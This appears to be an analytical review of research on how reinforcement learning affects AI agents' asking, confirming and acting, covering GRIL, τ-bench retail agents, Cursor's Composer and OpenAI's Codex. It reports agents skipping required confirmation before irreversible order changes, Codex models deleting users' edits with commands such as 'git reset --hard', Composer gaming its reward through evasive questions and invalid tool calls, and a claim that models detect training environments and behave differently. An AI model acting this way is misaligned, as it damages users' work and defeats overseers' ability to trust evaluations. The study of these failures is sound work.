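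GRIL rewards two stages separately. If the full reward for each stage is 1, the total for an incomplete problem is:

reward = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

Here *n* is the number of turns the model used before it reported the missing information, and a model that never reports it gets no reward. On a complete problem, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a needless report of missing information gets a penalty of 2.

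With these numbers, a model that always solves a problem once it has all the facts earns 1 if it reports a real gap at once and 0.85 if it guesses first and then reports the gap. A wrong first guess lowers its score by only 0.15, much less than a needless report does, so the model should guess first unless it is about 93% sure that something is missing. A real user would seldom point out a bad guess immediately and let the agent start again.

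The researchers built two test sets by deleting a sentence containing a number from each problem and having a language model check that the problem had become unsolvable. GSM8K-Insufficient has 865 school word problems, and MetaMATH-Insufficient has 1,130 more varied ones. The table gives results on GSM8K-Insufficient for the untrained model, the same model with a prompt warning that information may be missing, and the model after training with GRIL.

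| Model | Detected the gap: untrained | Same, warned | Same, GRIL | Solved the problem: untrained | Same, warned | Same, GRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 20.6% | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 96.5% | 41.3% | 66.7% | 72.8% |

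For three of the four models, the warning alone accounts for most of the improvement in detection. The paper's headline gain of up to 45% in detection matches the difference between the warned and trained versions of the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Its 30% gain in task success matches a comparison with supervised training on example dialogues, after which the same model solved 31.6% of the problems. On MetaMATH-Insufficient, GRIL raised the same model's detection from 4.2% to 88.2% and its success from 2.2% to 58.4%.

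The trained models reported gaps selectively. On a test set with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, the smallest Qwen2.5 model reported 86% of the gaps, and 96% of its reports were correct.

Qiu and colleagues also tested two kinds of unhelpful reply. When the simulated user mixed the missing fact with irrelevant chatter, success rose from 12.8% before training to 47.2% after it for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 51.4% to 69.7% for the 3-billion one. When the user gave an evasive reply such as "Don't ask me", the model was supposed to stop without inventing the fact. The smaller model's success rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%, while the larger one's barely changed, from 89.1% to 89.5%.

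GRIL shows that RL can teach a model to pause and then use the answer it receives. It doesn't show that ordinary RL removes the habit of pausing, because none of the baselines was trained with RL only on complete problems. The model asks with a fixed phrase and doesn't have to say which fact it needs, because the environment is already set up to supply it. GRIL therefore trains the decision to ask much more than the skill of asking a good question.

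### From mathematics to agents

The hallucination-tax study comes close to the two-copy experiment that the coding research lacks. The copies share a starting model, a training method and most of their problems, so the difference in how often they abstain comes from training. The models lost the habit of abstaining even though every prompt explicitly invited them to say "I don't know", which coding tasks for agents seldom do.

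But abstaining is closer to stopping than to asking. An agent that has learned to say "I don't know" about the leap-day rule won't invent one, but the user still has to work out what information the agent needs. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that asking takes longer to learn than abstaining, so success in restoring abstention may overstate how easily training could restore asking.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about confirmation. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage, so a model has no reason to weigh the consequences before answering.

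Another reason for caution is that the models trained in the hallucination-tax study, its replications and GRIL are small, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their RL was brief and narrow. Commercial models are much larger and go through many kinds of training, some of which may reward asking. Tülu 3, which went through a fuller sequence of training stages, lost only one or two points in its RL stage.

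Rereading a word problem won't supply a number it omits. An agent that can search for missing information, as Composer 2.5 did, has to judge when to stop looking, which makes it harder to reward abstention well.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports results from similar remedies for agents that answer questions using a search tool. Adding unanswerable questions to RL from scratch made the agents refuse too often, at a rate of 52.2% in one case. Agents that had supervised training before RL kept answering questions they should have declined. In another from-scratch run, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing produced a refusal rate of 99.9%. This is likely because an untrained agent seldom finds the right answer, so the small but certain reward for refusing is higher on average, and an agent that always refuses gets no practice at searching.

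## A customer-service agent that learned to skip confirmation

Unlike mathematics problems, customer-service tasks can test confirming as well as asking, because the agent must find out what a customer wants and then change their order. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on such tasks with a simulated customer in every episode. After training, one agent usually went ahead with a change even when it couldn't make out the customer's "yes".

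### A rule that the score leaves out

Some of the tasks come from τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Its retail part is an online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). The agent has six tools for reading records and seven for changing them. In each of 115 tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel an order or exchange an item. The customer follows a written scenario and gives details only when the agent asks for them.

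The agent also receives a written policy that requires it to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. This matters because the agent can change the items in a pending order only once and can't cancel the order afterward, so it can't undo a mistake.

The score doesn't depend on whether the agent followed this rule. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends, multiply two checks:

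reward = (1 if the final database matches the expected one, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, otherwise 0)

In one of their tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the water bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that makes the return without asking her scores 1, the same as an agent that describes the return and waits for her answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap but kept the rule-based reward because it is fast to compute and already difficult for models to earn. Bao and colleagues used only the database check as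 their training reward for the retail tasks.

Confirmation can still raise the score indirectly, because a customer who hears the wrong item read back can correct it. But once the agent has settled on the right change, the customer's "yes" adds nothing to the score, and asking for it may even be risky. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that τ-bench's simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never got to carry it out. If the task required that action, an agent that had followed the policy would presumably fail.

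### Hiding parts of the customer's replies

The other tasks come from ToolWOZ, which Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues built from an older collection of booking conversations (*Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, 2024). The agent talks to a simulated customer, searches for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, and makes bookings. The agent's score depends on whether it makes the right calls to the search and booking tools.

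Bao and colleagues used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, which have about 4 billion and 2 billion parameters. The retail training used 80 tasks and the booking training used 120. Each retail training step included eight attempts at each of eight tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b simulated the customer.

To imitate customers who leave things out, a program split each reply after the opening message into sentences and replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. In the paper's example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number, and requests a refund to the original credit card. The agent receives the first and third sentences with "[inaudible]" between them. The simulated customer's message history contains the full reply and doesn't show what was masked.

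Masking keeps the customer's goals and knowledge fixed, whereas telling the customer to be vague or using a weaker model to play it would not. The gaps it creates are still artificial, because a real customer who forgets to mention something leaves no marker in the text. Simulated customers also make their own mistakes. When Barres and colleagues had people review 50 retail conversations with GPT-4.1 as the customer, the reviewers found customer errors in 20 of them, and six of those errors prevented the agent from completing the task.

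### The masked "yes"

Before training, when the mask hid a customer's "yes", the 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After retail training with an unmasked customer, it went ahead 78% of the time, so it asked again at most 22% of the time. Bao and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on the final database, and conclude that this training teaches the agent to skip confirmation.

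The explanation fits the reward, but the measurement supports only a narrower conclusion. The customers' replies contained a "yes" that could be hidden, so in most of these cases the agent had probably described the change and asked for approval. It had largely stopped making sure of the answer. The paper doesn't report how often the trained agent changes an order without asking, or what it does when a customer clearly says no.

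It is also not obvious how training with an unmasked customer could produce this behaviour, since the agent never received an inaudible reply in training. One plausible explanation is that once the agent has read back the right details, almost every reply is some form of "yes", and the next step towards reward is to change the database. An agent that makes the change after any reply would then score about as well as one that reads the reply carefully.

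Masking the replies during training wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the hidden reply was a "yes", going ahead produces the correct database state, and asking again can't improve on it. Asking again is the better policy only if enough of the hidden replies are refusals or corrections, such as "yes, but refund the other card". Bao and colleagues give no figures for how their agents trained with masking handled a hidden "yes", so this remains untested.

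Order numbers are different because the agent can't change an order without knowing which one it is. In 5,210 retail conversations from training with a mask rate of 0.4, the agent asked 76% of the time when the mask hid a detail such as an order number, email address or postcode, and 94% of these gaps closed. This agent had practised with masked replies and the other had not, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the agent asks for the details it needs to get the database right and is careless about the approval it doesn't need, as the reward would lead one to expect.

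Unlike the coding agents trained on test suites, which had nobody to ask, this agent had a cooperative customer in every episode, and it still became much less careful about confirmation. Adding a simulated user to training is therefore not enough to keep an agent confirming its actions. The score also has to depend on confirmation, either directly or because unconfirmed actions often turn out to be wrong.

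The result compares the same model before and after training, which is a strength, but it is a side finding in an appendix. Bao and colleagues don't say how many masked confirmations they counted, give no margin of error, and report the figures for only one small model in one shop. The shift is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though a larger model might well treat "[inaudible]" with more care.

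### Confirmation in other retail agents

Some independent evidence suggests that small agents neglect confirmation in the same shop. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a different 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. During training, a second model analysed the agent's failed attempts and directed the creation of new tasks that exercised the same weaknesses. Early on, it found the agent leaving out basic steps, such as calculating a price difference. In later rounds, it found cases where the agent identified the right final action but didn't ask for the confirmation the policy required.

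Some of the new tasks required the agent to wait for confirmation. After training on all the new tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 66.4% to 74.9%, compared with 69.0% after training on general retail tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agent confirmed before or after training, so it is unclear whether the confirmation part of the training worked.

Their reward did include a penalty of 0.5 for changing an order before verifying the customer's identity, but it had none for skipping confirmation. This is probably because a program can detect an identity check by looking for a tool call, whereas a customer can say "yes" in many ways. For tests on τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) added a tool through which the agent requests the user's permission and receives it as structured data. The tool was built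 to detect rule-breaking, but a training environment could presumably use the same record for scoring.

Larger models also break rules in conversations that count as successes. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check each τ-bench conversation, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it accurately and respected the customer's wishes. GPT-5 itself succeeded in 79% of retail attempts by the ordinary score, but only 58% when the conversation also had to pass every check. Mistral-Large-3's rate fell from 68% to 16%. These figures cover many kinds of violation, so they don't measure how often the models skipped confirmation.

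Some violations found in such audits are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two duplicate flights and got full marks. The paper's checking tool flagged the agent for sending messages and making tool calls in the same turn, and for commenting on how much better the customer's itinerary now looked. Penalizing every broken rule in training would weight these lapses the same as an unapproved cancellation, unless the designers ranked the rules by importance.

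### Practising with incomplete replies

Bao and colleagues mainly asked whether training with customers who give incomplete replies helps agents serve such customers better. They tried fixed mask rates, a mixture that rotated between 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a curriculum that gradually raised the rate from 0 to 0.4. The table gives the 4B agent's success rates when tested with complete replies and with a mask rate of 0.4.

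| Replies during training | Retail: complete | Retail: masked | Bookings: complete | Bookings: masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Mask rate 0.2 | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Mask rate 0.4 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Curriculum | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

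An agent trained on complete replies lost 12.7 points in the shop and 10.9 points on bookings when the replies became incomplete. Bao and colleagues measure each remedy by the share of this loss that it recovers:

recovery rate = (masked score with the remedy − masked score after ordinary training) ÷ (complete-reply score after ordinary training − masked score after ordinary training)

The mixture's recovery rate was (77.8 − 74.6) ÷ (85.5 − 74.6), or 29%, on bookings and 15% in the shop. The curriculum recovered 7% on bookings and 8% in the shop. All of these gains are within the noise, since repeated tests of a single untrained model differed by as much as 4.9 points. For the 2B model on bookings, the mixture and the curriculum didn't help with masked replies and lowered its score on complete ones by 9 to 11 points.

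Training with masked replies did change the conversations. When customers' replies were left unmasked, the retail agent trained at a masking rate of 0.4 drew 28.7 sentences from the customer per conversation, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained on complete replies. The customer took no more turns, so the agent had apparently learned to get the customer to say more in each reply, in case part of it was masked.

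These results give reason to doubt that varying permission settings across training tasks would help, since training the agent on a mixture of conditions made little difference. The analogy is loose, because masking removes information the agent needs, whereas a permission setting could be stated at the start of the task.

### Asking more often

To make the agent ask for missing information, Bao and colleagues added an instruction to the booking tasks. It warned that replies might be incomplete and told the agent to ask the customer to repeat before using a tool. The agent asked about five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate barely changed, rising by 1.9 points for the untrained model and falling by 1.2 points for the trained one.

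To find out why, they took 150 places in booking conversations where the mask seemed to have removed a necessary detail, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the original reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask once, there, recovered 41% of this gain. Asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%, and telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%. An audit later found that 39 of the 150 places hadn't lost a required booking detail. On the 105 with correct labels, asking once recovered 25%.

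So a well-timed question helps, but the agent is poor at choosing when to ask. When the researchers asked the 4B models to list the details the customer hadn't yet provided, the models also listed more than half of the details they had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b wrongly listed only 2%. Some of the labels in this test were faulty too, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that larger agents would benefit more from being allowed to ask.

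Rewarding questions directly didn't work either. Bao and colleagues took a 4B booking agent that had already trained on complete replies and added a bonus of 0.1 for "repair moves", such as asking for missing information. One version gave the bonus for any repair move, and another gave it only for moves that recovered a masked detail. After 40 more training steps, neither version had improved success on 100 new tasks or made repair moves more common.

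GRPO learns only from differences between attempts, but the bonus seldom created any. The first version changed the training signal in 6.6% of groups, and the second in 1.9%. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses also went to routine questions after the customer's opening message. A penalty for changing an order without a "yes", which Bao and colleagues didn't test, might avoid this problem because it could apply to any attempt that changes an order.

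### STAGPO

Because ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, it can discourage a good question along with the mistakes that followed it. Bao and colleagues propose State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), which also compares individual turns. It works as follows:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a short note, hidden from the customer, recording what the task needs, what is still missing, and what its latest tool calls returned.
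2. A program reduces the note to a key. For bookings, the key contains the kind of booking, the next action, which details the agent knows, and the type of result from the last tool call. It leaves out the details themselves, so two attempts that know different dates can have the same key.
3. The program groups turns with the same key from different attempts at the same task, provided that at least three of the eight attempts are represented.
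4. Each turn in the group gets a return equal to the final reward multiplied by 0.95 for every turn remaining in the conversation.
5. The program subtracts the group's average return, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for the task, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

In an example adapted from the paper, four of eight attempts at a restaurant booking succeed, so the usual advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Three of the attempts reach the same point, where the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day.

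| What the agent does next | Return | Extra advantage | Total advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the day, succeeds 3 turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day, succeeds 5 turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day and fails | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The comparison penalizes the agent for the failed booking about twice as much as GRPO would, and it credits the questions that led to success. The notes can be inaccurate as long as they are consistent enough that attempts in similar situations produce the same key.

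STAGPO begins with a warm-up, a small round of supervised training on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The next table gives success rates for agents trained and tested at a mask rate of 0.4. It includes GRPO with and without the warm-up because the warm-up makes a large difference.

| Tasks and model | GRPO, no warm-up | GRPO, warm-up | STAGPO, warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookings, 2B | 72.0% | 62.5% | 76.8% |
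| Bookings, 4B | 74.8% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| Retail, 2B | 24.0% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Retail, 4B | 39.2% | 37.5% | 42.7% |

The evidence is strongest for bookings. All three STAGPO runs with the 2B model scored between 75.7% and 77.4%, above every other method compared, including InfoPO, which credits turns for the information they gain. When GRPO agents wrote the same notes but the program didn't group their turns, they reached only 60.1%, so the improvement comes from the grouping. The gains also carried over to customers who gave complete replies. The 4B results come from single runs.

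In the shop, the paper's headline gain of 16.6 points for the 2B model is STAGPO's improvement over GRPO without the warm-up. The improvement over GRPO with the warm-up is 1.0 point. STAGPO also used a modified retail reward, which gave failed conversations partial credit for correct changes to the database and deducted points for tool errors.

None of this shows that STAGPO preserves confirmation. It still scores task success, and Bao and colleagues list confirmation before acting among the things their rewards don't capture. The retail key records whether the agent verified the customer's identity, but has no separate entry for whether the customer agreed to the change.

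The discount may even slightly discourage confirmation. Suppose two attempts reach the same point with the right change ready, and the customer's answer is inaudible. One makes the change at once, while the other asks again and makes the same change a turn later. Both end with the correct database, but the second attempt's return is 5% lower at that point, so STAGPO gives more credit to the attempt that didn't wait for an answer.

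## Cursor's Composer: learning from real users

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on the reactions of the people who use it, whereas Bao and colleagues trained their shop agent with a language model playing the customer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that developers can simulate a computer quite faithfully, which is one reason RL works so well for coding. The person who oversees and directs the agent is much harder to simulate. A model playing that person will get some things wrong about how people behave, and the agent will learn from those errors. Training on real sessions avoids this problem.

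Cursor already puts effort into reproducing the computer environment its agent works in. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each simulated environment is a virtual machine that can run a browser, and Cursor maintains a second copy of its product's backend so that the agent's tools work much as they do for users.

Requests from working developers also differ from those in public benchmarks. The same report introduces CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. Its median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. Yet the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. Because the agent has to make larger changes with less instruction, it has more to ask about or guess.

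### A new version every five hours

Cursor calls its method real-time RL. It serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. This setting is unrelated to Claude Code's auto mode. Cursor records how users respond, turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards, and uses the rewards to update the model. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

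The cycle takes about five hours, which is fast enough that nearly all the data comes from the same version of the model that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even then, and that training on sessions from an older version would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Real users can't replace simulation entirely. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, said that in simulation a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times and have the attempts compared, as GRPO does. A user's request produces only one attempt, and a bad one annoys a customer instead of just wasting some computing time. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, added that people won't use a poor model, so it would get no feedback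 to learn from. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, which means the agent already has habits from training without users by the time real users influence it.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and it isn't clear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

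None of the three figures measures asking. If Cursor counts surviving edits as a share of the edits the agent made, an agent could raise the first figure simply by avoiding edits that users might reject.

### Asking to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The researchers wanted it to ask when a prompt was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses". The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the behaviour.

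A small invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a question scores 0, an edit that the user keeps scores +1, and an edit that the user rejects scores −1. If *p* is the chance that the user keeps the edit, then:

average score for editing = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

When *p* is below one half, this is below 0, so asking is better. The table applies the rule to three requests, again with invented numbers.

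| Request | Chance of keeping an edit made now | Average score for editing now | Chance after the user answers a question | What the reward favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leap-day fix, renewal date not given | 45% | −0.10 | 90% | Asking |
| Hard bug, clearly described | 30% | −0.40 | 30% | Asking |
| Easy change, vaguely described | 70% | +0.40 | 95% | Editing |

A user would want only the first result. The hard bug is already clear, so the agent asks its question to avoid a probable −1. The answer doesn't make the bug easier, so asking again still has a higher expected reward than editing. In the third case, a question would make a good result much more likely, but the agent goes ahead because its guess is already good enough. The reward makes the agent ask when it expects to fail, which is only loosely related to whether it is missing information.

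In coding tasks graded by tests, a wrong guess scores no worse than a question. Here a wrong edit scores −1, and a question scores halfway between success and failure. That difference is enough to make the reward encourage too many questions instead of discouraging them.

Cursor hasn't published its correction. In the invented example, a small fixed penalty for each question wouldn't be enough. With a penalty of 0.2, asking would still beat editing whenever *p* was below 40%, as it is for the hard bug. A better rule would also credit the question with the reward for the edit that follows. If the agent makes the edit after getting an answer, and *p′* is the chance that the edit is accepted, asking is worth 2*p′* − 1 − 0.2. This beats editing immediately when the answer raises the chance of acceptance by more than ten percentage points. The agent would then ask in the first and third cases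 and attempt the hard bug without asking.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. Treating every question as a negative example would teach the agent not to ask, so training has to be more selective about which questions it penalizes.

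*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor had already used RL on real users' reactions to improve Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. According to a summary by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, Cursor trained Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was above a target. Tab then made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. Much the same incentive caused problems in Composer, where a user who has delegated a bug fix still needs the fix. It suits autocomplete because a user who sees no suggestion can just keep typing.

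The Composer case is good evidence against the idea that RL inevitably makes agents ask less. It is weaker evidence about training without a user, because Composer's training here involved real users. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer asked before or after the change, or whether its earlier simulated training had made it ask less. They describe only questions asked in place of edits, so the case provides no evidence about confirmation.

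### Recognizing a simulated environment

Cassano gave Sequoia Capital's interviewer another reason for copying the user's computer closely. He said that a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently during RL than in production. He said the model tries tricks that earn more reward in the fake environment.

If this is common, an agent that stops asking in artificial tasks might still ask real users. But an agent that asks when it should in a simulated test might also behave differently in the product, so passing the test would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

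Cassano's claim is plausible, and he was well placed to observe it, but he offered no evidence beyond his remark. He didn't describe a particular episode, say how often it happens, or mention an experiment that changed only the signs of simulation. Composer 2.5's use of leftover files to recover deleted code shows that a model can exploit a synthetic task, but it could have done so without recognizing the task as synthetic.

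Cursor removes some clues that could reveal to an agent that it is in training. According to the technical report, the training environments route internet traffic through a controlled gateway without using the environment variables that usually reveal one, which makes the setting more realistic. A missing user is harder to disguise, because if an agent asks a question and nobody ever replies, the silence may show that it is in training.

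### What users' reactions leave out

Real users can teach an agent things that the designer of a simulated user might not think to include. They write terse requests, change their minds, and get annoyed by questions whose answers are in the code. They also work on their own projects, where the right choice may depend on a convention that nobody wrote down. A user who rewrites the agent's edit gives it information about that convention without having to explain it.

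Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make cheating harder to hide. An agent that exploits the grader in simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is partly right, but it depends on the reward capturing what users want. The reward failed to do that when the agent asked too many questions, and users' reactions alone evidently didn't correct the habit. Cursor's staff had to notice that the editing rate was falling and change the reward.

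Reactions are also a crude measure of what a person thinks. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab system, in which the editor records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. So a user who spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion is counted as having rejected it. Composer's signals are different and probably better, but any such system has to infer people's opinions from their behaviour.

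An edit can also survive because nobody looked at it. Suppose Composer fixes the leap-day bug by choosing 28 February, but the company wanted 1 March. The user sees that sign-up works again and accepts the edit. Most users' feedback reaches Cursor within an hour of the edit, but people might not notice the wrong date until after the next 29 February. By then, the training system will already have rewarded the guess. An approval that a user gives without reading the proposal also looks the same in the data as a considered one, so it teaches the agent that the proposal was fine.

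Rare harms are even harder to learn from. In another invented example, an agent that skips confirmation destroys a database in one session in 10,000, and that session scores −1 instead of +1. This lowers the average score by 0.0002. If asking for confirmation annoys one user in 1,000 enough to turn a +1 into a −1, asking lowers the average by 0.002, ten times as much. Training would therefore favour skipping confirmation, although most people would accept ten irritated users to save one database. More data wouldn't fix this, because a lost database scores the same as an unwanted edit. Designers would have to penalise severe harms much more heavily, or teach confirmation elsewhere, such as in simulation, where they can make accidents common without real losses.

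### Longer tasks and later models

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. An agent working in the background might get feedback from its user only every few hours, or less often. They also expect the feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of one edit. Cassano likewise expects Cursor to lengthen its training cycle again after working to shorten it.

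For asking, the loss may outweigh the gain. When a user rejects six hours of work, the rejection shows that the result was bad but gives little sign that the agent should have asked something in the first ten minutes. Cursor partly addresses this kind of problem in Composer 2.5. It finds a point in an attempt where the model could have done better and inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools after the model has called one that doesn't exist. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to possible next steps, and Cursor then trains the model to give similar probabilities at that point without the hint.

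A hint such as "the renewal date isn't specified" could presumably teach an agent to ask at the right moment, if the training system could detect when the agent should have asked but didn't. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication, among other behaviours, but doesn't mention clarifying questions.

Composer 2's developers built tests for related habits. One measures how the model handles ambiguous prompts, another checks whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, and a third measures how it responds to interruptions. The technical report doesn't give the results, so it doesn't show whether the balance between asking and editing has improved.

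The product page for Composer 2.5 still describes training on real interactions, with improved checkpoints several times a day. Cursor has also moved to larger models that it develops with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens from its product, some of which record how developers and agents work together. It doesn't say that users' reactions served as rewards. The RL it describes uses difficult problems in constructed environments, where engineers specify how to verify a solution. The tasks grew longer for the next models in the series, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes an RL run weighted towards problems that take many hours to complete.

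## OpenAI's Codex: simulating a user who edits the same files

Cursor's researchers argue that a person's reactions to an agent are hard to simulate. OpenAI simulated something simpler, a person who changes files while the agent is working on them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says OpenAI did this because it had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting data, when they came across edits a user had made during their work. Developers often keep working on a project while an agent fixes a bug in it, so an agent can easily come across such edits in ordinary use.

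### Changes the agent didn't make

Suppose the agent in the leap-day example has written a rule that renews subscriptions on 28 February. While it runs the tests, the user opens the same file, changes the date to 1 March, and starts adding a discount for long-standing customers. The agent rereads the file and finds code it didn't write.

The agent could keep the new code, ask about it, or get a clean copy of the file and redo its own fix. Git, the program that records a project's history, makes it easy to get a clean copy. One command that does this, `git reset --hard`, is on OpenAI's list of dangerous operations. It discards all changes to the files Git tracks that haven't been saved to that history. Here it would delete the unfinished discount along with the disputed date.

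OpenAI doesn't say where the tendency comes from. It may arise because an agent trained alone has no reason to expect anyone else's edits. In a container with a single agent, every change to a file comes from the agent or from a program it ran. Unfamiliar code probably comes from a bad edit or a command that went wrong, so restoring the file is a sensible repair. Restoring it also destroys no one else's work and needn't lower the agent's score.

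This is an inference, because OpenAI published no comparison of the same model before and after solo training. Conflicting edits also make a task harder, which could lead an agent to try more drastic commands however it was trained.

### Rewarding the agent for leaving edits in place

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a "user model" to the RL episodes. This simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

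OpenAI doesn't give the size of this reward or explain how it was combined with the reward for completing the task. These details could matter a lot, because an agent that leaves the user's 1 March in place will fail the hidden tests if they still require 28 February. It would learn to respect the edit only if doing so brought more reward than passing the tests, or if the builders made the tests match the edit.

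Such a reward is attractive because a program can presumably check it by looking for the simulated user's lines in the final files, which is much easier than judging whether a question was worth asking. But an agent that leaves 1 March alone and silently carries on, even though the rest of its code assumes 28 February, earns as much from this reward as an agent that asks which date the company wants.

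OpenAI added instructions to the prompt in the command-line version of Codex, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. So GPT-5.3-Codex practised leaving a user's work alone during training, but the instruction to ask came from the prompt. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model asked, with or without the instruction. A developer who runs the model in a different harness may not have the instruction.

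### Two tests with different results

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long attempt while leaving the user's work intact. The table gives the scores from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where higher is better and the maximum is 1.

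| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Long tasks: preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Long tasks: perfect reversion | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the avoidance test, which closely resembles its new training, but did worse than its predecessor on long tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that undoing changes selectively is a separate skill. An agent can pass the avoidance test by leaving unfamiliar code alone, but it has to know which changes it made in order to reverse them. A reward for not reverting the user's edits gives it little practice at identifying its own.

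Long tasks make it harder for the agent to tell its own edits from the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex condenses the record of its earlier work so that it can continue for longer, and the condensed version may not show who wrote each line. An agent that has lost track might restore whole files, removing the user's changes along with its own. The low preservation score is also evidence against the idea that training simply made the model reluctant to undo anything, since a reluctant model would have left the user's work in place.

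This explains why the training might not have helped on long tasks, but not why the scores fell. Both models scored low, and the fall could partly be noise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but if there were 100, a drop from 0.18 to 0.08 would be only about two standard errors.

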